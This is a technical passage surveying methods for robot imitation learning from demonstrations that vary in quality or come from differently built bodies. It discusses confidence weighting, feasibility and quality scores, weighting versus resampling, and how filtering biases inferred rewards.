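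IC-GAIL learns slowly when experts are rare, because the learner makes up only a share α of the blend, so changes in its behaviour hardly alter the discriminator's output. Wu and colleagues therefore raise the learner's share to at least 0.7, which biases the target. If α is 1/3, for example, a blend with a learner share of 0.7 would match the data perfectly when 52% of the learner's behaviour was non-expert. They acknowledge the bias but report that the policies still came close to optimal in four tasks.

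In tests of 2IWIL and IC-GAIL on simulated robots, an optimal policy and two partly trained ones each supplied a third of the steps, and 20% of the steps had labels. Both methods did much better than unweighted imitation of the same data. IC-GAIL ended with the better policies, but 2IWIL needed less practice. The labels came from a classifier trained on the demonstrations beforehand, not from people. Adding random noise to the labels did little harm on a four-legged robot, but human errors are not always random. For example, an annotator who ignores the learner's body will make the same mistake on every sideways route at the bookshelf.

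### Labels that rate actions

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *PN-GAIL* that 2IWIL can favour bad steps if they are common. In their example, the demonstrators choose between two actions in the same state, taking the one with a confidence of 0.2 five times as often as the one with a confidence of 0.8. Multiplying confidence by relative frequency gives 1.0 for the common action and 0.8 for the rare one, so the discriminator gives the common action the higher reward.

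PN-GAIL instead trains the discriminator on each demonstrated step twice, as expert behaviour with weight r and as non-expert behaviour with weight 1 − r. For a step the learner has hardly tried, a perfect discriminator gives a reward of −log(1 − r). This is 0.22 for the common action and 1.61 for the rare one, regardless of how often each appears.

2IWIL's weights are correct in this example if the label of 0.2 is the probability that the step came from the expert, because the expert then takes the common action more often than the rare one. The weights are wrong if the label rates how good the action is, which is what a human annotator will probably provide.

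Liu and colleagues also found a flaw in 2IWIL's classifier. When 20% of the steps have labels, the penalty ℓ(−g) has a negative coefficient for any labelled step whose confidence exceeds 0.2, unless the same step also appears among the unlabelled ones. The classifier can then lower its loss without limit by increasing its output for that step, so it overrates labelled steps and underrates the rest. To counter this, PN-GAIL adds a term that balances the two sets and has an expected value of zero. Liu and colleagues report that PN-GAIL outperforms the baselines on six control tasks, although it still needs some labels.

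### Other sources of information about quality

Labels may be easier to obtain for another robot, such as a simulated one. In *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Adversarial Confidence Transfer*, Cao, Wang and Sadigh (2022) train an encoder that turns the labelled robot's steps into lists of numbers, and a decoder that predicts confidence from those lists. They then train a second encoder, for the learner, until discriminators cannot tell the two robots' lists apart. The discriminators also compare short runs of consecutive steps, because with single steps alone, laying down the bottom half of a burger bun might match putting on the top half.

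In a simulated reaching task, labels from a seven-joint arm helped a five-joint arm succeed in 92.8% of attempts, compared with 42.8% without weights and 100% with the true confidence values. In a harder version, where the arms' states had less in common, the figures were 52.4%, 21.2% and 59.6%. Only the labels are transferred between robots here, because the learner's demonstrations all come from its own body. The method also assumes that every action of one robot has a counterpart for the other. The arms at the bookshelf violate this assumption because the three-joint arm has no equivalent of a sideways move.

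A small set of expert demonstrations can also be used to judge a larger mixed set. Many methods keep steps from the mixed set that resemble expert steps. ILID, the method in *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2024), keeps steps that lead to states the expert visited, because a learner that has strayed needs examples of how to get back. It trains a classifier to recognise expert states, finds such states in the mixed data, keeps a fixed number of steps before each one, and trains the learner by weighted behaviour cloning. It had the best results on 20 of 21 benchmarks, typically by a factor of two to five.

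ILID evaluates an action by its outcome for the demonstrator, but the same action may have a different outcome for a learner with a different body. In the bookshelf example, the sideways route and the route over the top both end with the book in the same slot. If the expert set includes that final state, ILID will keep the last steps of the sideways route as good examples, even though the learner's arm cannot perform them.

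In *Imitating the Imperfect* (ICML 2026), Pan, Lu and colleagues infer the quality of each step from who recorded it. They assume that all demonstrators mix the same good and poor behaviour in different proportions. Suppose that 80% of Ann's steps and 20% of Ben's are good, and that each recorded half the data. A well-trained classifier that predicts who recorded a step will give Ann a probability of 0.8 if only good behaviour produces that step, and 0.2 if only poor behaviour does. If it gives Ann a probability q, the probability that the step is good is (q − 0.2)/0.6.

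The 80% and 20% aren't known in advance, so LEOS-IL starts with random guesses, scores the steps, re-estimates each person's share as the fraction of their steps that score above 0.5, and repeats. The scoring model would fit the data equally well with good and poor swapped, so an expert has to judge at least one step. The policy then trains by trial and error with the scores as its reward, while the learner's own attempts help to refine the scoring model. LEOS-IL did better than the baselines and came close to methods trained only on the good steps, both when the demonstrators' shares of good steps ranged from 10% to 90% and when they ranged from 5% to 15%.

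The assumption that all demonstrators share the same good behaviour fails when their bodies differ. If Ann controls a seven-joint arm and Ben a three-joint arm, the classifier can tell them apart by their routes, so the scores will partly reflect which arm made the motion.

### Weights learned during imitation

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Weight Imperfect Demonstrations*, use no labels, expert set or demonstrator identities. Their method, WGAIL, repeatedly recomputes the weights during adversarial imitation:

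w(s, a) = [(1/D − 1) π(a|s)]^(1/(β+1))

Here D is the discriminator's estimate that the step came from the learner, π(a|s) is the probability that the learner's policy takes action a in state s, and β is a constant. A policy that improves on the demonstrators' would favour actions with a high advantage A, meaning a higher return than the demonstrators' average from the same state, which gives a weight of exp(A/β). Since A is unknown, Wang and colleagues estimate it as the logarithm of how often the demonstrators take the action in that state, so the weights favour the demonstrators' most common actions.

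WGAIL works if good demonstrations resemble one another and mistakes vary, as Wang and colleagues expect them to. With data from one poor and one optimal policy in equal parts, a simulated four-legged robot trained with WGAIL travelled 182 units, compared with 114 for unweighted imitation and 178 for the optimal policy. WGAIL had the best result in six of eight such settings. However, it failed on the four-legged robot when 12.5% or fewer of the demonstrations were optimal, and Wang and colleagues call its gains on Atari games minor.

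Skilled demonstrators with a different body are a problem for WGAIL because they are as consistent as skilled demonstrators with the learner's body. If they supply half the data, their habits may count as the norm. The two parts of the weight formula can also have opposite effects on a step that the learner cannot make. The discriminator recognises the step easily, which raises its weight, but the policy may seldom choose the action, which lowers it. WGAIfO, which gave very unreliable weights in the point-mass experiments, is the state-only version of WGAIL.

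### Why confidence fails across bodies

*Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021), which learns confidence scores and a policy together, lists the need for identical dynamics among its limitations. In Wu and colleagues' derivation, this requirement arises because the learner's target is the expert's behaviour, which it can match only if its body can make the expert's moves.

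Weighting demonstrations by confidence alone can leave the learner with data almost entirely from another body. In the swimmer data that Cao and Sadigh used, 1% of the demonstrations are optimal ones on the learner's body, 49.5% are poor ones on that body, and 49.5% are optimal ones from another body. Perfect confidence labels give both optimal policies a confidence of 1 and the poor one 0. Because expert demonstrations make up 50.5% of the data, each gets a weight of about 2, and the other body's share rises from 49.5% to 98% after weighting. More accurate labels would not help, because these labels are already right about the demonstrators.

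Using returns as labels does not solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues and *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) both used the demonstrator's normalised reward as the confidence score for 2IWIL because they had no human labels. If the data came from robots with different bodies, this would give the highest confidence to the strongest robot, whose demonstrations are often the hardest for a weaker learner to reproduce.

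A demonstrator weaker than the learner can cause the opposite problem, a run that is feasible but poor. Suppose the learner can move 25 mm per step and the demonstrator only 10 mm. The demonstrator's best run along a 500 mm path takes 50 steps, but the learner could finish in 20. Every step is feasible for the learner, so the feasibility score is 1. An annotator who knows the demonstrator's limits would call the run optimal. But if the reward is −1 per step, the run's return is −50, while the learner could have achieved −20. Comparing returns can reveal this gap only if the dataset also contains a faster run that the learner can follow.

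### Return compared with nearby starts

Cao and Sadigh measure quality by return. They assume that someone can give each demonstration's return, even if nobody can write down the reward function, and that returns are comparable across bodies.

Raw return favours demonstrations with easy starts. In a driving task, a car that starts next to the goal and drives badly can earn a higher return than a car that starts far away and drives perfectly. Selecting demonstrations by raw return would therefore keep mostly short runs, and the policy would learn little about long ones.

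Cao and Sadigh therefore compare each demonstration with the best one from a nearby start. If η is the return of a demonstration that starts at s₀, the score is

quality = exp(−(η − f(s₀))² / 2σ²)

where f(s₀) is the highest return among demonstrations that start within a distance δ of s₀ and have a feasibility score above 0. The constant σ sets how far a return can fall short before the score drops. They chose this bell-shaped curve over linear scaling because it filters out very low returns more effectively.

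The table shows the effect for four feasible runs in an invented driving task where each step costs one point and σ = 20.

| Run | Return | Score against the best run overall | Score against the best nearby run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the goal, direct | −5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Near the goal, wandering | −20 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Far from the goal, direct | −40 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Far from the goal, with a detour | −70 | 0.01 | 0.32 |

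Scoring every run against the best one overall gives the car that wanders near the goal more than three times the score of the car that drives perfectly from far away. Comparing each run with nearby runs corrects this. The wandering run still scores 0.75, even though it takes four times as long as necessary, because the score measures the absolute shortfall in points, not the shortfall relative to the task.

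The comparison also depends on which demonstrations are nearby. A poor demonstration with no better feasible neighbour is compared only with itself and scores 1. If δ is too large, easy and difficult starts share a standard again. Cao and Sadigh add that two starts may be close together but on opposite sides of an obstacle, so their best returns can differ greatly. The feasibility condition is also loose: a demonstration with a feasibility score of 0.05 can set the standard. If the learner cannot match that return, a fully feasible demonstration next to it will get a low quality score.

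Cao and Sadigh tuned σ on one task for each kind of robot, with values from 40 for the swimmer to 500 for the four-legged robot. In a test on the slow car, a range of values worked, but performance dropped sharply outside it. A very small σ exaggerates slight differences between good demonstrations, and a very large one gives good and poor demonstrations almost the same score.

### Multiplying the two scores

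The final score is the product of feasibility and quality. Cao and Sadigh argue that a demonstration is useful only if neither score is low, and a product enforces this better than an average. An infeasible demonstration with a perfect return scores 0 with a product but would score 0.5 with an average. In the swimmer data, perfect scores would leave only the 1% of demonstrations that are optimal and come from the learner's own body.

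A low product of the feasibility and quality scores does not show which score caused it, so it is better to store them separately. A poor demonstration is less useful to any learner, but an infeasible one may still suit another robot, and the demonstrator may be able to repeat it more slowly or along another route.

Cao and Sadigh tested the product on the same ten settings as the feasibility score. For each setting, they chose a mix of demonstrations on which unweighted imitation would fail.

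| Environment | Optimal, same body | Poor, same body | Optimal, different body |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-link arm | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Driving | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Swimmer, four-legged robot, three-joint arm | 1% | 49.5% | 49.5% |

They compared the product with 2IWIL, IC-GAIL and SAIL, which assumes that the demonstrations are good. They also tested a score that used only raw return. In the swimmer, four-legged robot and three-joint arm settings, the start hardly affects the best possible return, so this score is equivalent to the quality score alone. The next table gives each final policy's return, again comparable only within a row.

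| Setting | 2IWIL | IC-GAIL | SAIL | Raw return | Both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-link arm, turns clockwise only | −135 ± 3 | −121 ± 15 | −130 ± 7 | −112 ± 4 | −94 ± 10 |
| One-link arm, turns anticlockwise only | −119 ± 6 | −127 ± 10 | −129 ± 8 | −119 ± 11 | −91 ± 4 |
| Slow car | −5,189 ± 1,754 | −8,189 ± 1,696 | −5,743 ± 1,043 | −4,812 ± 765 | −654 ± 103 |
| Fast car | −5,632 ± 84 | −7,202 ± 403 | −8,976 ± 1,772 | −5,913 ± 1,924 | −1,429 ± 672 |
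| Swimmer, back joint locked | 74 ± 9 | 26 ± 8 | 13 ± 0.4 | 63 ± 5 | 122 ± 13 |
| Swimmer, front joint locked | 124 ± 5 | 15 ± 6 | −3 ± 1 | 150 ± 3 | 167 ± 6 |
| Four-legged robot, legs near x-axis | −247 ± 241 | −46 ± 6 | −255 ± 5 | 689 ± 648 | 1,979 ± 83 |
| Four-legged robot, legs near y-axis | 1,449 ± 297 | 1,532 ± 133 | 1,239 ± 92 | 1,389 ± 356 | 1,709 ± 412 |
| Three-joint arm, simulated | −1,148 ± 22 | −2,241 ± 273 | −1,645 ± 208 | −1,124 ± 85 | −979 ± 89 |
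| Three-joint arm, real | −915 ± 96 | −876 ± 503 | −1,498 ± 78 | −902 ± 23 | −500 ± 201 |

The product had the highest average return in all ten settings. Its lead was clear in most, but not for the four-legged robot with its legs near the y-axis. The largest gains came in the driving task, where the start matters most. Scoring by raw return did about as badly there as scoring by feasibility alone, which supports comparing returns with those from nearby starts.

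SAIL had a lower return than unweighted imitation in eight of the ten settings. It is designed for demonstrators with different bodies, but it cannot ignore poor demonstrations, which made up at least 49.5% of every mix. On the swimmer, 2IWIL did much better than SAIL and IC-GAIL. Cao and Sadigh attribute this to the poor demonstrations, which did more harm there than those from the other body.

That also helps explain why weighting by quality alone did fairly well on the swimmer, even though perfect quality weights would have left mostly demonstrations from the other body. A learner that roughly imitates a skilled stroke probably still moves forward. But those demonstrations did some harm, since the return from quality alone rose in the test that replaced them with poor ones.

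None of the published methods in this comparison was built for data with both faults, so their low returns were predictable. Comparing the product with each score on its own is a fairer test. It is less certain how much the product would help with an ordinary dataset. When Cao and Sadigh raised the share of optimal demonstrations on the learner's body far enough, unweighted imitation also learned the best policy, so the scores made no difference.

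## Turning scores into weights or a filter

A deviation is a distance, often in the mixed units of a robot's state, and it must be converted into a number that sets how much each demonstration counts in training. The conversion determines whether a nearly feasible demonstration keeps any influence, and whether a thousand infeasible demonstrations can outweigh a hundred useful ones.

### From deviation to weight

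The table lists five published ways to turn scores into weights or a filter. In it, d is the deviation of a step or a demonstration, D is the discounted sum of the distances along a whole demonstration, and e is the error of a reconstruction model.

| Source | Weight | Applies to | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and Sadigh | 1 − (d − d_min)/(d_max − d_min), limited to 0–1 | Demonstration | Both bounds from replays of the learner's own motion |
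| Cao and colleagues | exp((−D − C)/σ) | Demonstration | C from the best-followed demonstration, σ by hand |
| Takahashi and colleagues, 2025 | exp(−d/(2σ²)) | Step | σ = 0.15 |
| Takahashi and colleagues, 2026 | Average of six terms exp(−dᵢ/σ), then 0 or 1 | Step | Cut-off 0.7; ten low steps in a row reject the demonstration |
| Takebayashi and colleagues | (τ_high − e)/(τ_high − τ_low), limited to 0–1 | Step | Percentiles of the demonstrations' errors, rising during training |

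For each kind of robot, Cao and Sadigh tuned the size of the disturbance in their upper bound on one task. They used 0.0005 for the swimmer, 0.001 for the car and 0.1 for the three-joint arm. On the swimmer, a wide range of sizes gave a high return.

Taking the smallest replay gap as the lower bound can give feasible demonstrations scores well below 1. Suppose replays of the learner's own motion have gaps between 2 and 10 mm, typically 6 mm, and the upper bound is 20 mm. A feasible demonstration with the typical gap then scores 1 − 4/18, or 0.78. The median gap would be a safer lower bound because it does not depend on a single unusually accurate replay.

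In Cao and colleagues' formula, C is the highest total reward that any demonstration received. The reward is −D, so the weight equals exp(−(D − D_best)/σ), and the demonstration that the learner follows best always gets a weight of 1. Demonstrations are then sampled in proportion to their weights. C doesn't affect this sampling because it multiplies every weight by the same factor. The scale σ alone sets how quickly the weights fall with distance, by a factor of ten for every 2.3σ. Cao and colleagues do not report the value of σ they used.

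A weight of 1 therefore marks the best demonstration in the dataset, which may be infeasible for the learner. If every demonstration at the bookshelf went sideways around the books, one of them would still get a weight of 1. Cao and Sadigh's bounds would probably give all of them 0, because the bounds are based on what the learner can do.

Takebayashi and colleagues' thresholds are also relative to the dataset, because they are percentiles of the demonstrations' errors. If the upper threshold is the 60th percentile, 60% of the demonstrated transitions get some weight, whether or not the learner could make them. Half of the demonstrations in the multi-speed test were infeasible, so any percentile above 50 would have let some of them in. Ideally the percentile would be no higher than the share of feasible data, but that share is usually unknown.

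The weight formula in the 2025 version of FABCO is easy to reimplement incorrectly because it squares σ but not the gap. Halving σ therefore cuts the tolerated gap to a quarter. With σ = 0.15, the weight falls to 0.37 at a gap of 0.045. If the poses are scaled so that the workspace runs from 0 to 1, this gap is about 22 mm along the workspace's 500 mm side.

### A fault that the average hides

The 2026 version of FABCO drops any step whose average score over the six pose coordinates is below 0.7. If only one coordinate is off, the average is still at least 0.83, so the step passes with a weight of 1. If two are off, the filter rejects the step only if both are badly wrong. When both are equally wrong, each must score below 0.1, which takes a gap of more than 2.3σ.

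The result also depends on the direction of motion. Suppose a demonstration is too fast and the robot falls short by 4σ in the direction of travel. If the motion follows the x-axis, the average is 0.84 and the step passes. If the motion runs diagonally between x and y, each coordinate is 2.8σ short, the average is 0.69, and the filter drops the step. On a circle traced at a constant speed that causes the same shortfall, the filter would pass steps near the four points of each lap where the motion is parallel to an axis. Each pass restarts the count of consecutive low steps, so the demonstration is less likely to reach the ten that would reject it.

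One simple remedy is to use the lowest of the six scores instead of the average. Another is to combine the gaps before converting them to a score. Takebayashi and colleagues do this by averaging the errors over the coordinates. Since an error has no upper limit, one very large error can still bring the weight to 0. The 2025 version of FABCO also avoided the problem by applying one exponential to the gap in the whole pose.

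The published rule for the vibrating handle is also odd, because it triggers vibration only when the average score is 0.3 or lower. A motion that is too fast in the plane of the table affects mainly two coordinates, so its average score would stay near 0.67 or higher and the handle would not vibrate. But vibration did slow people down in the circle task, so the system probably used a different rule. If it followed the published rule, demonstrators would have had no warning about steps scoring between 0.3 and 0.7, which the filter later dropped.

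### Numbers of demonstrations

The influence of a group of demonstrations is its average weight times its size. Suppose 100 demonstrations come from agents similar to the learner and have a weight of 0.9, while 1,000 come from very different agents and have a weight of 0.05. The group sizes match three of Cao and colleagues' simulated settings, but the weights are invented. The similar group has a total weight of 90 and the dissimilar group 50, so the dissimilar demonstrations still account for about 36% of the total weight. To reduce their share below 5%, each would need a weight under about 0.0047, because 1,000w/(90 + 1,000w) has to be less than 0.05.

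| Weight of each dissimilar demonstration | Share of total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 91% | 1,100 |
| 0.05 | 36% | 235 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 123 |
| 0.0047 | 5% | 111 |
| 0 | 0% | 100 |

A score of 0.05 nearly removes a single demonstration's influence, but an exponential formula gives every demonstration some weight, so a large enough group still matters. To hold the dissimilar group to 5% of the total weight here, its deviations must exceed those of the similar group by at least 5.2σ. If the groups were equal in size, 2.9σ would be enough. This may partly explain why the return of Cao and colleagues' policies fell as they added more demonstrations from dissimilar agents.

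A linear formula with an upper bound avoids the problem because it reaches exactly 0. Another option is to square the weights, which for an exponential formula is the same as halving σ. In the example, squaring reduces the dissimilar demonstrations' share to 3%, but it also lowers the weight of a nearly feasible demonstration from 0.5 to 0.25.

Takebayashi and colleagues' multi-path test had 20 feasible and 30 infeasible demonstrations. The infeasible ones had an average weight of only 0.07 at the end of training. But by the same calculation, if all the demonstrations are equally long, the infeasible ones had 13% of the total weight, up from 3% at iteration 100.

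The length of a demonstration also affects its influence, because these methods sample transitions, not whole demonstrations. At the same weight per step, a demonstrator who takes 50 steps to cross a table has two and a half times the influence of one who takes 20. Dividing each step's weight by the number of steps in its demonstration removes this effect.

The last column of the table shows the effective sample size, a common check on weighted data. It equals (Σw)²/Σw², the number of equally weighted samples that would give an average with the same amount of noise. In the example it is 140²/83.5, or about 235. Removing all the dissimilar demonstrations lowers it to 100, so by this measure the contaminated dataset looks more than twice as good. The maximum, 1,100, occurs when all the weights are equal and the scores have no effect.

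This happens because the formula contains only the weights. It measures how evenly they are spread, on the assumption that every sample comes from the behaviour the learner should copy, so an infeasible demonstration adds to the count just as a feasible one does. The effective sample size is still useful for detecting the opposite problem, where a few demonstrations dominate. If one demonstration has a weight of 1 and 999 others each have 0.001, it is only about 4.

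Contamination requires a separate check. If the demonstrators are labelled, one can easily add up the weight each contributes. Without labels, one can add up the weight of all demonstrations whose deviation is larger than any that the learner's own motion produces.

### Weighting the loss or sampling by weight

Weights can be applied through the loss or through sampling. Loss weighting draws demonstrated steps uniformly and multiplies each step's error by its weight. Weighted sampling draws steps in proportion to their weights and counts each drawn step's error equally. If the weights average 1, both methods give the same expected gradient, but their gradients on individual batches differ.

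Cao and Sadigh chose sampling because very large weights cause numerical problems. Their score never exceeds 1, so weights can become that large only after normalising. In their swimmer data, perfect scoring would keep only ten of the 1,000 demonstrations, and scaling the weights to an average of 1 would give each of the ten a weight of 100.

Cao and colleagues chose sampling for the opposite reason. If a batch contains only demonstrations with low weights, the gradient is close to zero and the iteration is wasted. When 1% of the steps are useful, 53% of random batches of 64 contain none. In Cao and colleagues' mix, about 9% are useful, so a batch with none is rare, but a typical batch has only about six useful steps.

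An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, give a more general reason. They consider data from two groups whose shares of the dataset are f₁ and f₂ but should be a₁ and a₂. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients from the two groups, the average squared gradient of a single sample is

sampling: a₁g₁² + a₂g₂²

loss weighting: (a₁²/f₁)g₁² + (a₂²/f₂)g₂²

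When a useful group is rare, f₁ is small and the term a₁²/f₁ becomes large. In the example with 1,100 demonstrations, the similar group makes up 9% of the data and 64% of the weight. If both groups have gradients of equal size, the average squared gradient is 4.7 times larger with loss weighting. This factor equals 1,100 divided by the effective sample size of 235, so the effective sample size does measure the noise that loss weighting adds here.

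An and colleagues show how such noise can change the result of training. They construct a loss with two valleys, one for each group. The deeper valley belongs to a group that should make up 60% of the data but supplies only 10%. With a learning rate of 0.5 and loss weighting, a run that started near the bottom of the deeper valley moved to the other valley within a few steps, whereas with sampling, a run that started farther away settled in the deeper valley. Their stability conditions imply that the deeper valley is stable for learning rates up to 0.33 with loss weighting and up to 2 with sampling.

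These limits do not transfer directly to imitation learning. An and colleagues analyse plain gradient descent, while Cao and Sadigh train with Adam, which rescales each update. An and colleagues' experiments cover regression, classification and a prediction task from reinforcement learning, but not imitation. Still, when demonstrators differ from the learner, a small group of useful samples usually has to outweigh a large group of others, as in the situation An and colleagues describe.

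With sampling, if ten demonstrations hold nearly all the weight, they fill every batch, and a large network may memorise them. Sampling also requires a weight for every step in the dataset before drawing a batch. Takebayashi and colleagues' weights change at every iteration, so sampling would mean rescoring the whole dataset each time. Putting the weights in the loss requires scoring only the current batch.

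The two methods also differ when all the weights are low. Sampling uses only relative weights, so a dataset in which everything scores 0.05 trains exactly like one in which everything scores 1. In behaviour cloning with loss weighting, multiplying all the weights by a constant changes the size of the updates but not the best policy. In adversarial imitation, it changes the reward. With a perfect discriminator, the two rewards in Takebayashi and colleagues' setting would be

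loss weighting: log(1 + w·p_demonstrator/p_learner)

sampling: log(1 + (w/w̄)·p_demonstrator/p_learner)

where w̄ is the average weight. In the multi-speed test, w̄ was about 0.08 at iteration 100 and 0.53 at iteration 3,000. Loss weighting therefore made the demonstrations' pull on the policy weak at first and stronger later, even for demonstrations whose relative weight stayed the same. This may be sensible while the feasibility estimates are still unreliable, but Takebayashi and colleagues did not compare it with sampling.

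### Weights per step in behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning treats every recorded state as a separate example, so it can use a different weight for each step. The 2025 version of FABCO minimises

Σ wₜ |aₜ − π(sₜ)|

where aₜ is the action from the inverse dynamics model and π(sₜ) is the policy's action. The choice of error matters as much as the weights. With absolute error, a flexible policy learns the weighted median action for each state. If similar and dissimilar demonstrations pass through the same state and take different actions, and the dissimilar ones hold 36% of the weight, the median is still the similar group's action. With squared error, the policy learns the weighted average and moves 36% of the way towards the wrong action.

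Low weights do little in states that only infeasible demonstrations visit. No feasible demonstrations show other actions there, so a flexible network will fit the infeasible actions even at a weight of 0.01. Only a weight of exactly 0 prevents this, and then the policy has no data for those states. This favors a filter when the infeasible part of the data covers states that the feasible part doesn't, as the sideways route at the bookshelf does.

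The 2026 version of FABCO uses weights of 0 and 1 as a filter. Its policy predicts actions in chunks of eight, and each action gets its own weight. If only the fourth action is infeasible, the policy still trains on the other seven. A single weight for the whole chunk would either discard the seven feasible actions or keep the infeasible one.

Takahashi and colleagues tested the filter on demonstrations from people who had both visual and vibration feedback. The table shows the trained policies' success rates on the robot.

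| Task and data | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Peg insertion, first half of the demonstrations | 76% | 32% |
| Peg insertion, all demonstrations | 90% | 88% |
| Circle tracing, first half of the demonstrations | 64% | 36% |
| Circle tracing, all demonstrations | 88% | 88% |

Takahashi and colleagues conclude that the filter helps most when data are limited. But their limited data were the first half of the demonstrations, which people recorded while still learning to respond to the feedback, so they probably contained more infeasible steps. Training on a random half would separate the two explanations. With all the data, the filter barely changed the success rates, though the robot's paths stayed significantly closer to the demonstrations. Only five people supplied these demonstrations, so the results could be quite different for another group.

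### Weights for segments and whole demonstrations

Dropping steps one by one can leave a gap that the policy cannot cross. If a filter removes the middle of the sideways route at the bookshelf, the policy still learns to start along that route and then reaches a state where it has no data. FABCO guards against this by dropping the whole demonstration if ten steps in a row score low, and otherwise dropping only the low-scoring steps. This limit is crude, because a fast stretch of ten steps in open space may be harmless if the robot can follow the same path more slowly.

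Weighting each segment is a compromise between the two. It suits demonstrations with separate stages, such as reaching, grasping and placing, where one stage may be infeasible and the others useful. To score a segment on its own, the learner has to start at the segment's first state, so the score is meaningful only if the learner can get there. *PHUMA*'s four-second clips of human movement work this way, since a tracking policy can practise each clip separately.

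In behaviour cloning, using one weight for a whole demonstration wastes its good steps when other steps are infeasible. It wastes less in adversarial imitation, because a policy usually has to get past the infeasible steps before it can use the rest.

Cao and Sadigh acknowledge that equal weights within a demonstration fail to emphasise its most important transitions. They argue that this does no harm because these transitions appear in many high-scoring demonstrations, so their chances of being drawn add up. This is plausible for a step that every good demonstration needs, such as lifting the book above the stack. However, the chances also add up for any other common step, including waiting at the start. A brief but decisive moment, such as the release of a tossed block, may last only one or two frames out of a hundred, so it would still rarely be drawn.

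In adversarial imitation, the weights apply only to the demonstrations, not to the learner's own transitions. Cao and colleagues use the weights to choose which demonstrated transitions the discriminator sees, so the policy learns to match the weighted mix. Takebayashi and colleagues put the weights in the discriminator's loss. Weighting each step separately is less risky in their method than with a one-step check, because steps the learner cannot reach get low weights without a rule about consecutive failures.

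## Reward learning when some demonstrations are infeasible

Besides producing a policy for the learner, people often want to keep the inferred reward to train other robots or retrain the same robot in a new place. An infeasible demonstration can harm the learner's training and still be good evidence of what the demonstrator wanted, so removing it can improve the policy but distort the reward.

### Matching average features

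Many later methods build on the approach of Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It describes each path by a few numbers, its features, such as its length or the time it spends near an obstacle. The reward is a sum of the features f multiplied by coefficients θ, and learning means finding the coefficients. Many policies have the same average features as the demonstrations, and the method picks the most random of them. With deterministic dynamics, each path then has the probability

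P(path) = exp(θ·f(path)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(θ·f) over all available paths. Training repeats one adjustment:

θ ← θ + step size × (average features of the demonstrations − average features of the learner)

If the demonstrated paths are shorter than the learner's, the adjustment raises the reward for short paths. The coefficients stop changing when the two averages agree.

The learner's average features can match those of the demonstrations only if its body can produce them. Suppose a learner can move at most 25 mm per step, and the only feature is average speed. If five demonstrations move at 20 mm per step and five at 40 mm, the target is 30 mm, which the learner can't reach. The coefficient for speed then grows without limit, and the learner always moves at full speed, even though the demonstrations it could have followed all move at 20 mm per step.

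If each demonstration has a weight wᵢ, the target becomes the weighted average Σwᵢfᵢ/Σwᵢ. The table shows the effect of giving the five fast demonstrations a lower weight.

| Weight of each fast demonstration | Target speed (mm per step) | Can the learner match it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | No |
| 0.5 | 26.7 | No |
| 0.33 | 25 | Only by always moving at full speed |
| 0.1 | 21.8 | Yes |
| 0 | 20 | Yes |

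Any weight below a third gives a target within the learner's range, but only a weight of 0 recovers the speed of the feasible demonstrations.

A target that the learner can match can still be wrong. Suppose the seven-joint arm at the bookshelf passes 300 mm to the left of the books in half its demonstrations and 300 mm to the right in the other half. Its average sideways displacement is zero, which the three-joint arm can match exactly by staying in its plane, even if it drives the book straight into the stack. A collision feature would prevent this, but only if the designer thinks to include one. Checking for a mismatch in the averages is therefore not a reliable way to detect infeasible demonstrations.

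Adversarial methods replace the chosen features with a neural network, the discriminator. *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* (2022) points out that if the learner cannot generate the demonstrated transitions, a large enough discriminator can perfectly distinguish them from the learner's own, and its reward no longer guides the policy.

### What a filter does to the inferred reward

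Suppose ten demonstrators travel to the same place. Eight take a short, steep route that the learner cannot climb, and two take a long, flat one. All ten could have taken either. With only two routes, the maximum-entropy formula gives

P(short)/P(long) = exp(R_short − R_long)

Eight choices against two make this ratio 4, so the short route's reward is higher by ln 4, or about 1.39.

A feasibility filter removes the eight steep demonstrations and leaves two, both on the long route. Raising the long route's reward always makes these two choices more probable, so the best-fitting reward difference has no upper limit, and the filter has reversed the inferred preference. This is selection bias, because the filter selects demonstrations by whether the learner can reproduce them, and that is related to the route choice the inference tries to explain.

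Soft weights cause the same reversal more gradually. If each steep demonstration has weight w, the difference is ln(4w). The two routes look equally good at w = 0.25, and the long one looks better by 1.61 at w = 0.05. Most implementations penalise large coefficients, which keeps the answer finite but does not correct it. Under a standard normal prior on the difference, the short route looks better by about 0.90 with all ten demonstrations, and the long one looks better by about 0.67 with only the two left after filtering.

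The bias does no harm if the learner needs a policy only for this map, because it can take only the long route whatever the reward. It does harm if someone reuses the reward for a learner that can climb, which will then take the long route unnecessarily. It can also harm the original learner on other maps if the reward depends on features. For example, a reward that penalises steepness in general will keep the learner off gentle slopes it could manage.

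The conclusion changes if the two demonstrators who took the long route could not climb either. They had no choice, so their demonstrations contain no information about which route is better. All eight demonstrators who could climb took the short route, so the estimated reward difference in its favour has no upper limit, and ln 4 was an underestimate. If one of the two could climb, the ratio is eight to one and the difference is ln 8, or 2.08. Inferring the reward correctly therefore requires knowing what each demonstrator could do, as well as what the learner can do.

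### Inferring the reward under the demonstrator's dynamics

One alternative is to keep every demonstration, calculate path probabilities with the demonstrator's dynamics, and then plan with the learner's. An infeasible demonstration gets full weight, because its probability is relative to the other paths the demonstrator could have taken. The table shows the four combinations for the two routes, assuming all demonstrators could climb.

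| Demonstrations | Dynamics used for the inference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | Demonstrators' (both routes available) | Short route better by 1.39 |
| All ten | Learner's (long route only) | Target unreachable; short route's reward grows without limit |
| Two on the long route | Demonstrators' | Long route better without limit |
| Two on the long route | Learner's | No information about the difference |

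Filtering is safe if the inference also uses the learner's dynamics, as the last row shows. Under those dynamics, the two remaining demonstrations had only one possible route, so they don't determine the difference, and a penalty on large coefficients would leave it at zero. The learned reward is incomplete, but it contains no false preference.

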